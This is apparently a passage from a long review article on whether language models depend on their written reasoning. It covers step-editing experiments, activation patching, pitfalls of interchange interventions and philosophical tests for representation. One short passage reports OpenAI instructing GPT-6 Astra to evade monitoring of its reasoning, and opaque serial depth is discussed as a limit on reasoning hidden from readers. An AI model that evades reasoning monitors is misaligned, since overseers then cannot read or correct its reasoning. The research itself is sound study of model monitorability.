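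On a school problem, the model can reach the answer without the written step, because the question is still in its context and the calculation is easy to redo. But a model that recovers from a bad step may still have been using the steps it wrote down. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill on paper depends on the subtotals, but would still notice if somebody changed one from 12 to 70. Jia and Mu tried to separate continuations that silently ignored the alteration from those that corrected it. The share that an AI judge classified as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on how they worded its instructions, so only the share of wrong answers is reliable.

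That share also has a weakness, because almost any disturbance will cause more errors on a problem that the model can barely solve. Jia and Mu partly address this by showing that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted words. Predicting which answer each alteration should produce, as in the experiment with invented names, would have given stronger evidence.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) made such predictions for 12 models on more practical tasks. In one task, a model graded a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and then giving a score. In another, it predicted the output of a short program after writing down the intermediate values of each variable. A fixed rule C turns the written steps m into the correct result C(m), so each edited version m* has exactly one correct result, C(m*).

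The researchers first checked whether a model's result followed from its own steps. They then edited the steps and checked whether the new result followed from the edited steps. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed the first check and the percentage that passed both, for four sizes of the Qwen 3 model.

| Model | Grading: own steps | Grading: both | Program: own steps | Program: both |
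|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 92 | 68 | 48 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 82 | 67 | 54 | 22 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 85 | 75 | 66 | 24 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83 | 70 | 74 | 16 |

On the programming task, the largest model gave answers that matched its own steps most often, but it followed edits to those steps no better than the smallest of the four models. The prompt still contained the program and its input, from which a capable model can work out the output. In the grading task, the score depends on adding up the checklist, so the models had more reason to use it. Most of the failures disappeared when Somov and colleagues let models pass the edited steps to a tool that applied the rule for them.

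A model's steps and its answer can agree because both come from the same input, so agreement is weak evidence that the answer depends on the steps. A model may also be right to ignore an edit to its steps. Many of the edits replaced a correct step with an incorrect one, so the model could pass the test only by giving a wrong answer to the original problem.

### Two audits with conflicting results

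Researchers have also swapped activations between runs with and without written reasoning. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, took activations from a run without reasoning and put them at the positions where the model had written its reasoning in another run. They measured how far this lowered the logarithm of the probability of the answer, and did the same at randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning. With Δ_r for the drop at the reasoning and Δ_o for the drop elsewhere, their score at each layer is

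score = max(0, Δ_r − Δ_o) / (Δ_r + Δ_o),

with a score of zero if both drops are tiny. If the drops are 3 and 1, for example, the score is 0.5.

Qwen3-4B, whose answers usually followed the swapped steps in the lookup experiment, scored 0.0000 here. The questions needed only a yes or no and drew on general knowledge, so the model may have hardly needed its written reasoning. But the formula can also give zero when the reasoning matters. The positions outside the reasoning include the question, and if damaging them lowers the probability just as much, the two drops cancel out. The answer may also depend on information that the model had already moved out of the reasoning by the layer being tested, and the researchers warn that a low score does not necessarily mean that the model bypassed its reasoning. Oddly, DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot, scored about ten times as high as Qwen3-8B.

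Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took the activations at a single token of a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run in which they had told the model to answer directly. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of school problems with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of problems, at least one such insertion led to the correct answer, often even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

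That figure counts a problem as solved if any one of a very large number of attempts works. With n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 200-token text tested at 16 layers allows 3,200 attempts. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of working, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and typical success rates in the experiment were much higher, between about 20% and 34% depending on the model and layer. Those rates are still a better guide than the 99.5%. When the researchers replaced successful states with random ones of the same size, about a fifth still produced the right answer.

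It is also unclear what the successful states contributed. States from verbs and names worked better than those from numbers, but they also more often caused the model to write out its reasoning after all. So a state may have succeeded by making the model start reasoning rather than by carrying an intermediate result. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), reports that a simple probe can tell the successful states from the others, but this would be possible whether those states carry intermediate results or only trigger reasoning.

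### Which sentences change the outcome

Long reasoning texts contain plans, doubts and checks as well as calculations. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 such texts by a model with 14 billion weights, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They kept the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence S with one that meant something different, T, and compared the resulting answers:

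importance = D_KL[ p(answer | T) ‖ p(answer | S) ].

D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. By this measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or backtracked on an earlier idea, while calculations mattered less.

The older method of cutting the text off gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. Bogdan and colleagues explain that this method can miss the influence of early sentences. Suppose a plan in the third sentence reliably leads to a decisive calculation in the fiftieth. If the researcher asks for an answer after the fourth sentence, the model will get it wrong, so the plan seems to have had no effect.

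Continuing the text has the opposite limitation, since it can miss a step that the answer depends on. If somebody deletes "3 + 4 = 7" from a solution, the model will probably write it again and still get 12. By this measure the sentence has little importance, although the answer may depend entirely on the 7. This method finds where the reasoning could have gone differently, whereas swapping a step tests whether the result depends on the step's content.

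Readers are poor at guessing the results of such experiments. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people the reasoning of two models on school problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences the model had needed in order to write it. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and every participant got fewer than half the questions right. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was correct only 40% of the time.

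One question concerned a runner's training, and the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because the model wrote something else when the researchers removed that line. The model could do without the line that stated the length of the sprints, which a reader would more naturally choose, because the problem also gave the length. The experiment tested what determines the next sentence, which can be a matter of phrasing. People might do better at identifying the steps that the final answer depended on, but none of the questions asked about that.

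### The case against reading the text as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that readers should not treat the steps a model writes down as an account of how it reached its answer. Their main evidence comes from small networks they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm solved it, and the path, so the researchers could check every step a trained network wrote. The networks often gave a correct path after an invalid record, and the validity of the record only weakly predicted whether the path was correct.

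They then trained networks on records that belonged to different mazes. These networks found paths about as well as the earlier ones, and sometimes better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. They also trained language models to answer questions, and the models trained on incorrect intermediate steps outperformed those trained on correct ones. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the intermediate text helps because it follows a consistent pattern, regardless of its meaning.

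They also criticise the excitement over DeepSeek-R1's "aha" moments, in which the model interrupts itself as if it had just realised something. A person who says "aha" has usually had a change of mind. The model, they argue, has no such internal state, and its next pass differs from the last only by one more word of input.

The maze experiments show that a network can benefit from a text without using its meaning, but not that every model works this way. In the lookup experiment, replacing one name with another changed the answer to the one that followed from the new name, which a consistent pattern alone would not explain. Evidence on "aha" moments also suggests that the text can reflect changes inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found that these moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where their probes detected a large shift in the answer the model was heading for. The word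 may accompany the shift without causing it.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because a model can depend on its written steps even when a reader misunderstands them. Kambhampati and colleagues object to users relying on those steps, and they explicitly exempt research on how the steps help the model. They report that showing people a model's reasoning made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

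### Problems that are too long to solve in one pass

If a model can't solve a problem without writing, its answer must depend on the text in some way. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) formalize this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. During a pass, information in a standard language model moves only upwards through the layers. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes a token and then reads it. One pass can therefore perform only a limited number of sequential operations, however many it performs in parallel.

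They define a network's depth as the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. They exclude enormous circuits, since otherwise a giant look-up table could compute anything at little depth, like the table machine. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion weights, the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

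where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20.

Now suppose a problem needs n operations in sequence and one pass allows d. A model that writes k tokens before its last pass can do at most (k + 1)d, so

k ≥ n/d − 1.

A problem with 30,000 sequential operations would require the largest Gemma 3 model to write at least two tokens. The guarantee is therefore weak for any one problem, though a real model probably uses its depth much less efficiently than the bound allows. The argument also holds only if the problem has no shorter solution, which is hard to prove.

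A model's answer can depend on writing text without depending on what the text means. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute in parallel. But dots that are the same for every problem can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so they don't help with calculations whose steps must be done in sequence. Those calculations require tokens that vary with the result, although the tokens could encode it in a way that no reader would recognise.

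Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the text to keep its ordinary meaning mainly because models first learn to write by imitating people. They add that this reason weakens as developers train models more heavily for correct answers alone. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that tests based on difficulty can't establish that a model relies only on its text or writes down everything that matters.

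In most of the experiments, models depended more on their written steps when the task was harder. Jia and Mu's altered steps misled the model more often on harder tasks, and Boppana and colleagues could cut far less text on hard questions than on easy ones. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also saw higher scores on school problems that took more calculation. But in the lookup experiment, the larger model used its steps about equally at every length, perhaps because writing them down already helped when there were only two.

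*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) compares models with public weights and reports that the depth of a single pass has grown slowly in recent years. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Designs that pass vectors forward in place of words could greatly increase this depth. Even at a fixed depth, a better model may do more in each pass, so it may immediately answer a problem that its predecessor had to work out in writing.

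In most of its tests, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggested that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

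## When does a positive or a negative result mislead?

After a swap, a network may give the predicted answer even though it doesn't normally use the intermediate step, or keep its usual answer even though it does use it. Both kinds of misleading result have several known causes, and researchers have found checks for most of them.

### Waking an idle pathway

A swap can produce the predicted answer by a route that the network never uses on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to check by hand. It copies its input, x, to its output, y, by way of three units:

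h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The first unit holds the number, but no later computation uses it. The second unit would strongly affect the output, but it is zero for every input. The third unit holds the same number as the first and carries it to the output. The table shows the results for a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

| What comes from the source run | Units after the swap | Output |
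|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The first and second units | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the researcher swaps only the state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. This component differs between the two runs because the first unit differs. But writing the new component back changes the first two units equally, so the second unit rises from 0 to 2, a value it never has otherwise. The output is 5, as it would be if the direction carried x.

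Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people and then have one give something to the other. The giver's name appears twice, and the model usually ends the sentence with the other name. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John then hands over some milk, it predicts "Mary". Earlier work had found that, as an intermediate step, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to pick the other name. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for the signal in a block of units in layer 8 that seemed to contribute little to the task.

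Swapping along the identified direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds, by 46.7%, but swapping the entire block increased the preference by 8%. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later parts of the network shrank the reduction to 13.5%.

Such blocks can contain many misleading directions. This one has 3,072 units, but the model condenses their activity into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

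The same search worked well on the main list of activations at the last word, after layer 8. The swap reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the name-picking heads.

### The dispute over the test

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these effects illusions. Inputs naturally cause some variation that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will usually have an idle part too. Removing that part may weaken a genuine effect. The paper's example is the third unit of the small network, which both sides agree carries the number. With its idle part removed, swapping in the source value gave 1.8 instead of 5.

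That figure depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the rest of the direction at its reduced length. Rescaling the rest to length one, which they say Makelov and colleagues' code does, brings the output back to 5. They expected rescaling to make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. The misleading direction then also gives 5, because both directions have the same remainder in this network, so the test can't tell them apart with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the axes swaps the roles of the two directions.

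Wu and colleagues thought the search had failed on GPT-2, because the swap changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They also warned that log odds can make a trivial change look large. For example, if a model's preference for a name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, its log odds fall by half. But GPT-2 started with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% reduction in log odds brings that to roughly 6 to 1. This is a substantial change for a block whose activations as a whole had no such effect.

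The block might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the swap changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues considered this but thought it unlikely, partly because the search also succeeded with random weights. The two sides agree on much of the method. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024.

### States that no input produces

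Idle pathways are one danger of putting a network into an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common methods produce such states, including a form of distributed alignment search. Unnatural states are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal position of the state (1, 0) with the vertical position of the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the circle.

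An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if it is unusual only in ways that later layers ignore. But it may activate units that are inactive for every natural input. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, an intervention gave the expected answer only because it activated such a unit. In another, an intervention worked as expected in some contexts but produced a wrong answer in others.

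Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by making the search also keep swapped states close to the average of natural states with the same values. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this made the states more natural without making the swaps less accurate. In small artificial tests, the resulting directions also worked better on new cases. They caution that the method lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

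The software library *reward-lens* (2026) automatically flags unusual states and treats them as suspect if they have a large effect on the output. But swapping a real step should also have a large effect, so a flagged swap needs further checks.

### Comparing part of a state with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing each swap found by a search with a swap of the whole state at the same site. The whole-state swap involves no search, so it shows what the network itself passes on from that site.

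Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w measure how strongly the output responds to a change in each activation. For small changes, swapping along a direction d of length one has the effect

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

If one divides the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of swapping everything. A single direction can exceed this total only if the others push the output back. The largest effect any direction can have on one pair of inputs is

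½(w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖),

where ‖w‖ and ‖Δ‖ are the lengths of w and Δ.

In the network with three units, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1). Swapping the whole state adds 4 to the output, but swapping only along the direction with the largest effect adds about 8.3. A search for large effects could therefore find a swap that raises the output from 1 to about 9.3, although the source run outputs only 5.

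Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same problem in 14 language models. At the last state before the output, distributed alignment search with its usual training objective had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The same was true at 16,489 of 18,221 sites inside six small models. At 4,300 sites, the search found effects, most of them small, even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a swap of another part of the sentence.

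The excess came mainly from the search objective, since most of it disappeared when the researchers kept the method but changed the objective to matching the effect of the whole state. Inside the networks, more than half of the excess depended on attention, because a learned swap can make later positions attend to a site they would otherwise largely ignore.

They recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole state alongside that of any learned swap, and not treating a site as used if only the learned swap works there. This comparison needs inputs that differ only in the intermediate step, because swapping the whole state also transfers everything else it carries. The comparison also measures only the size of an effect, and a direction isn't necessarily wrong because its effect is larger than the whole state's. The direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a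 larger effect, 140.7% against 123.6%.

The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" is less prone to this error because Gurnee and colleagues calculated its directions from ordinary text and did not select them for their effect on the swaps.

### A search that can find any step

A search for an intermediate step can also succeed because the researcher's translation computes that step itself. Suppose the maker of the table machine numbered its rows at random, so that no part of the row number stands for the first sum. A researcher could still build an elaborate translation that looks up the dial settings for each row, adds the first two numbers, and stores the sum in its own slot.

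For 2, 3, 4, the slot holds 5, the sum of the first two numbers. The researcher replaces the 5 with 7 and runs the translation backwards, which gives a row whose first two numbers add up to 7 and whose third is 4, such as the row for 2, 5, 4. The display then shows 11, as predicted for a machine that adds in steps, even though the adding happened in the translation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

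- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, there is always a reversible translation of the network's states that makes the network agree with the algorithm under every interchange intervention that uses values some input could produce. The second condition ensures that any step can be computed from the state, and the third ensures that there is always a state that gives the required answer.

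The theorem doesn't guarantee that a search will find the translation, but Sutter and colleagues often found one in practice. They tested language models with random weights on the task about Mary and John, where the intermediate step is the order of the names. Interchange accuracy reached 100%, although these models could not do the task at all. Linear translations, like those in distributed alignment search, came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model.

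One remedy is to limit the search to linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues recommend when there is reason to think the network stores the step linearly. But they also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, and Tanyel and Ayvaz's results show that even one linear direction can overstate an effect. Another remedy is to report how accuracy rises with the complexity of the map, though nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

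Testing on new material is more informative, but the material has to differ in whatever the search could have memorised. When Sutter and colleagues trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. They would have missed this if they had tested it on new sentences with familiar names.

Wu and colleagues had raised a similar objection to an experiment on factual recall by Makelov and colleagues. That experiment searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on a single pair can succeed by copying over the answer from the source run, so its success shows little about how the model recalls facts in general.

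### Several accounts of the same network

Even a strict search may find more than one explanation, as Méloux and colleagues (2025) did in every case they examined in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Intervention tests did not single out one explanation either, because several algorithms could pass the same tests and an algorithm could match more than one place in the network.

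Some of this ambiguity does not affect whether the network went through a step. We could describe the register in the stepwise machine as holding a + b or as holding 18 − (a + b). Both descriptions predict the same result for every swap, and under both the machine combines the first two numbers before it uses the third.

Ambiguity matters more when the possible accounts differ on whether the system represents the step. For example, a site might hold the sum of a and b under one account, but a and b separately under another. Only the first account includes the step. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that there may be more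 than one way to match a given network to a given algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. That might be enough for steering a model, but not for finding out whether it used a step, since two equally useful explanations could differ on whether it did. Méloux and colleagues also mention requiring an explanation to meet several independent criteria. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests one such criterion, that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in the data.

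Preferring compact explanations has the same weakness as Dennett's Thrifty Producer Principle, because training does not guarantee a simple network. A better approach is to find an intervention for which the accounts predict different answers. To test whether a network represents a sum or the two separate numbers, researchers can try to swap only one of the numbers.

### When other components compensate

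A negative result can mislead when another part of the system makes up for the part removed. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed the output of one attention layer in a language model and found that another layer compensated for the loss. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. GPT-2 small has backup heads of this kind for the task about Mary and John.

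Suppose the stepwise machine had two registers that both held a + b, and used the second only when the first was empty. Emptying either register alone would leave the display unchanged, so someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the machine didn't need the sum. Emptying both at once would change the display.

An interchange intervention would work better here. With 3, 4 and 5 on the dials, overwriting the first register with 9 would change the display from 12 to 14, because nothing would trigger the backup. But if the machine averaged the two registers, the same swap would give 13. This is neither the original answer nor the predicted one, so a test that counts only changes to the predicted answer would score it as a failure.

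*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes a different explanation of self-repair, in which later components always cancel part of what earlier ones contribute, whether or not there is damage. Suppose a component contributes 3 of the 9 points in favour of an answer, and a later component always subtracts a third of the total. Normally 6 points remain. Without the first component, the later one receives 6 points and leaves 4, so the measured loss is 2 instead of 3. The later component seems to have repaired some of the damage, although it followed the same rule both times.

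On this view, replacing an activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input applies different doses of the same intervention. Testing a range of doses could show how strong the counterweight is, which a single ablation cannot. But the paper notes that the most systematic earlier study found self-repair noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, so counterweights may not explain every case.

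### Looking in the wrong place or for the wrong form

A step may also go undetected because it is spread over several components. Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 for the signal about the order of the names. Swaps in the main list of activations after layer 8 succeeded about 70% of the time, but when they searched each attention head in that layer separately, every head scored 0%. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%, and the score approached its maximum only when they combined all the heads.

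Single heads may still contribute despite the zeros, because this measure counts only changed answers and misses shifts in the odds that are too small to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued for log odds on these grounds, noting that three components that each shifted the odds by half would together reliably change the answer. Log odds are more sensitive but easier to misread, so it makes sense to report both measures.

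The choice of layer also affects the result. In the same experiment, swaps succeeded about 11% of the time just before layer 8 and 69% just after it. By layer 9, the model had begun to represent the correct name itself. A test a few layers earlier would have found no signal, while one that comes too late can miss a step the model has already used, as happened with written steps in Qwen3-4B.

A search in the right place can still miss a step if it can't detect the form in which the network stores it. In one of their networks, Sutter and colleagues looked for the step of judging whether two objects match. Linear maps were much less successful in the third layer than in earlier ones, but more flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. The swaps alone can't show whether the third layer stores the step in a non-linear form or the flexible maps computed it themselves.

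Sutter and colleagues also used the flexible maps to search for the identity of the first object. Their scores stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, but further experiments suggested that the information was there and the maps were too weak to isolate it. An earlier search by Geiger and colleagues had produced a similar score, which seemed to show that the network had kept only the relation between the objects. That conclusion now seems less certain, although a network can retain an object's identity without using it.

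*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear form. It reports no known example in a large pretrained language model of a variable that affects the output and has a non-linear representation. This gives researchers some reason to rely on linear methods, but those methods are unlikely to find such an example.

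A search can also fail because it targets the wrong variable. Early work on the network trained on Othello moves suggested that its representation of the board was non-linear. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear representation by testing for whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

### How much a missing effect counts

Psychologists face the same difficulty with aftereffects. If the brain completes stripes across the blind spot at a later stage than the one that adapts, Cumming and Friend's negative result is like looking in layer 3 for a signal that appears in layer 8. It would be evidence against completed stripes at the stage the aftereffect measures, but not elsewhere in the brain.

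Several small doubts can add up to a large one. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident of having searched the right place, and equally confident about the timing, the form of the representation and the absence of backups. If these are independent, the chance that the test would detect a real step is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

If the test never gives false positives, a missing effect is only about 1.7 times as likely when the step is absent as when it is present (a probability of 1 versus 0.59). Testing thousands more inputs would barely help, because a search in the wrong layer fails on all of them.

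A positive control checks whether a method could have detected the step, by running the same procedure on a step of similar strength that is known to be present. For the blind spot, the researcher could show real stripes to the other eye at the matching location and check that they increase the aftereffect. For a network, the researcher could train a similar model to use the step and see whether the search finds it. If the search misses a step that was deliberately trained in, its failure on the original network is very weak evidence that the step is absent.

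### What a convincing result would include

Suppose a model says that the animal that spins webs has eight legs. To show convincingly that it used "spider" as an intermediate step, researchers would choose the layers and the size of the search in advance. They would swap "spider" for several other animals and check that the answer changed to the right number each time, including for animals and wordings not used in the search. The same swaps should change the answers to other questions, such as what the animal eats.

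They would compare the effect with that of copying the whole state from a question that differs only in the animal. They would also repeat the search on an untrained network and with scrambled labels, and check that the swapped states resemble the states the model produces for questions about the new animal. They would then test the most plausible rival explanation, for example, that the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8".

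To show convincingly that the model did not use "spider", researchers would need a positive control in which the same method found a middle fact of similar strength. They would also need to search every layer between where the model reads the description and where the answer appears, change several sites at once in case there are backups, try more than one form of representation, and measure changes in the odds as well as in the answer. They would report the smallest effect they could have detected.

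Direct evidence of a shortcut would strengthen the negative case. Researchers could train a language model to give a wrong number of legs for "the animal that spins webs", then ask about spiders in other words. If only the original wording gave the wrong number, this would suggest that the model had linked the answer to the wording rather than to the animal.

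## Does an effect that depends on a step show that the step is represented?

Suppose that an intervention passes all these checks. Researchers have found a state that varies with the middle fact, and changing the state changes the answer as they predicted. They still need an argument to get from there to the claim that the model represents the fact. The simplest version is:

1. A state R varies with the step S.
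2. A later result depends on R.
3. Therefore, the system represents S.

Both premises can be true of a system that does not represent S. Suppose the table machine has a motor that runs hotter when the first two dials show larger digits, and the display goes blank if the motor overheats. The temperature varies with a + b, and the display depends on the temperature. But overheating would blank the display whatever caused it, and no part of the machine uses the temperature as a sum.

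An interchange intervention would detect this case. If a researcher set the dials to 2, 3 and 4 and brought the motor to the temperature it reaches when adding 6 and 1, the display might go blank, but it would not show 11, the sum of 7 and 4.

A rifle's firing pin, which Shea (2018) discusses in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, is harder to exclude. The pin's position varies with whether somebody has pulled the trigger, and the shot depends on the pin. Pushing the pin forward without pulling the trigger would also fire the rifle, so the pin would get a perfect score in an interchange test. Yet it seems pointless to say that the pin represents the user's finger, because the mechanical explanation already covers everything the rifle does.

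### Three conditions for a neural network

Some of the disagreement is about the word "represent". In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three senses in which researchers use it. In the most permissive sense, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The second requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later processes could use. The third requires the system to use the information. Baker and colleagues do not rank these senses, because each suits some kinds of research.

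Information alone cannot explain error, though. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. At first the person reaches left for things on the right. The visual system carries as much information about where things are as it did without the glasses, so the amount of information cannot explain the mistake. A natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents where things are.

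In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding turns these ideas into three conditions that researchers can test on a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as conditions that different theories can share, and does not claim that they fully define representation.

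A probe can test the first condition. Let Z be the property, h the activations, and L the probe's average error on new inputs, measured in bits as cross-entropy. The error can't be smaller than the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known, so

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

The sum of two random digits has an entropy of about 4 bits. A probe with an average error of 0.5 bits would therefore show that the activations carry at least 3.5 bits about the sum.

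For the second condition, the researcher reduces the information about Z and checks that the output gets worse "in an expected way". Harding gives an example from a referee. A model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two words to about 50% each. Suppose the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were". Its output has got worse, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the intervention must have damaged something else, such as information about tense.

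This kind of accident is likely, because the same activations usually carry information about many properties. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives this as a reason why disabling neurons provides only limited evidence about what they represent. Harding therefore also requires the intervention to leave other properties roughly unchanged, as measured by probes trained to read them. Nobody can train a probe for every property, so in practice the evidence is a matter of degree.

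The third condition concerns the model's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly labels the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and that someone suggests the cause was mistaking "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether BERT became more likely to accept the sentence.

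Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his own conditions. Harding includes it because representation is supposed to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures, but Yetman argues that neither explains anything by itself. A model could correctly represent a spider and still get the number of legs wrong, or mistake it for a scorpion and get the number right. This is a good reason not to equate misrepresentation with failure, but correcting a suspected misrepresentation is still a useful test, because the hypothesis predicts which wrong answers a researcher should be able to fix and how.

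### Applying the conditions to a swapped fact

The experiment that changed "spider" to "ant" inside Claude meets the first condition, because the researchers could read the animal from the middle layers even though the question did not name it. It also does well on the second, because the answer changed to 6, as one would expect if the model had used the state as information about which animal the question described. The swapped directions might also have carried part of the answer, but the timing of the effects makes this unlikely.

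The evidence on misrepresentation is weaker because the researchers caused the error themselves. After the swap, the state stood for an ant while the question was about a spider, and the model gave an ant's number of legs. Harding's test would begin with a question that the model gets wrong without intervention. If the model answered that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs, and its activations indicated an ant, then replacing "ant" with "spider" in those activations should correct the answer to 8.

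Biran et al. and Kim et al. repaired wrong answers, but the models in their experiments seem to have had the right middle fact and failed to use it, so the repairs don't show that a wrong middle fact had led to a wrong answer.

Even when a state meets all three conditions, it may be unclear what it stands for. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could stand for an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. Similarly, the state that affects the model's answer about the number of legs might stand for a spider or for any eight-legged animal. Swapping "spider" for "scorpion" would help to decide between the two. If the state stands for the species, the model should still give the same number of legs, but it should now say that the animal has a sting in its tail.

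Chalmers also points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the system believes, aims at, or is only supposing for the sake of argument. He proposes that researchers try to identify these propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, and eventually keep a running log of the important ones in an AI system.

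By this standard, the swap shows that the model used the concept of a spider, but not that it judged the animal in the question to be a spider. A researcher could get closer to showing that by asking about two animals in one prompt and checking that a swap changes the answer for only one of them. The researcher could also ask the model to suppose that ants spin webs, then check whether it uses "ant" for questions within the supposition and "spider" for questions about real animals.

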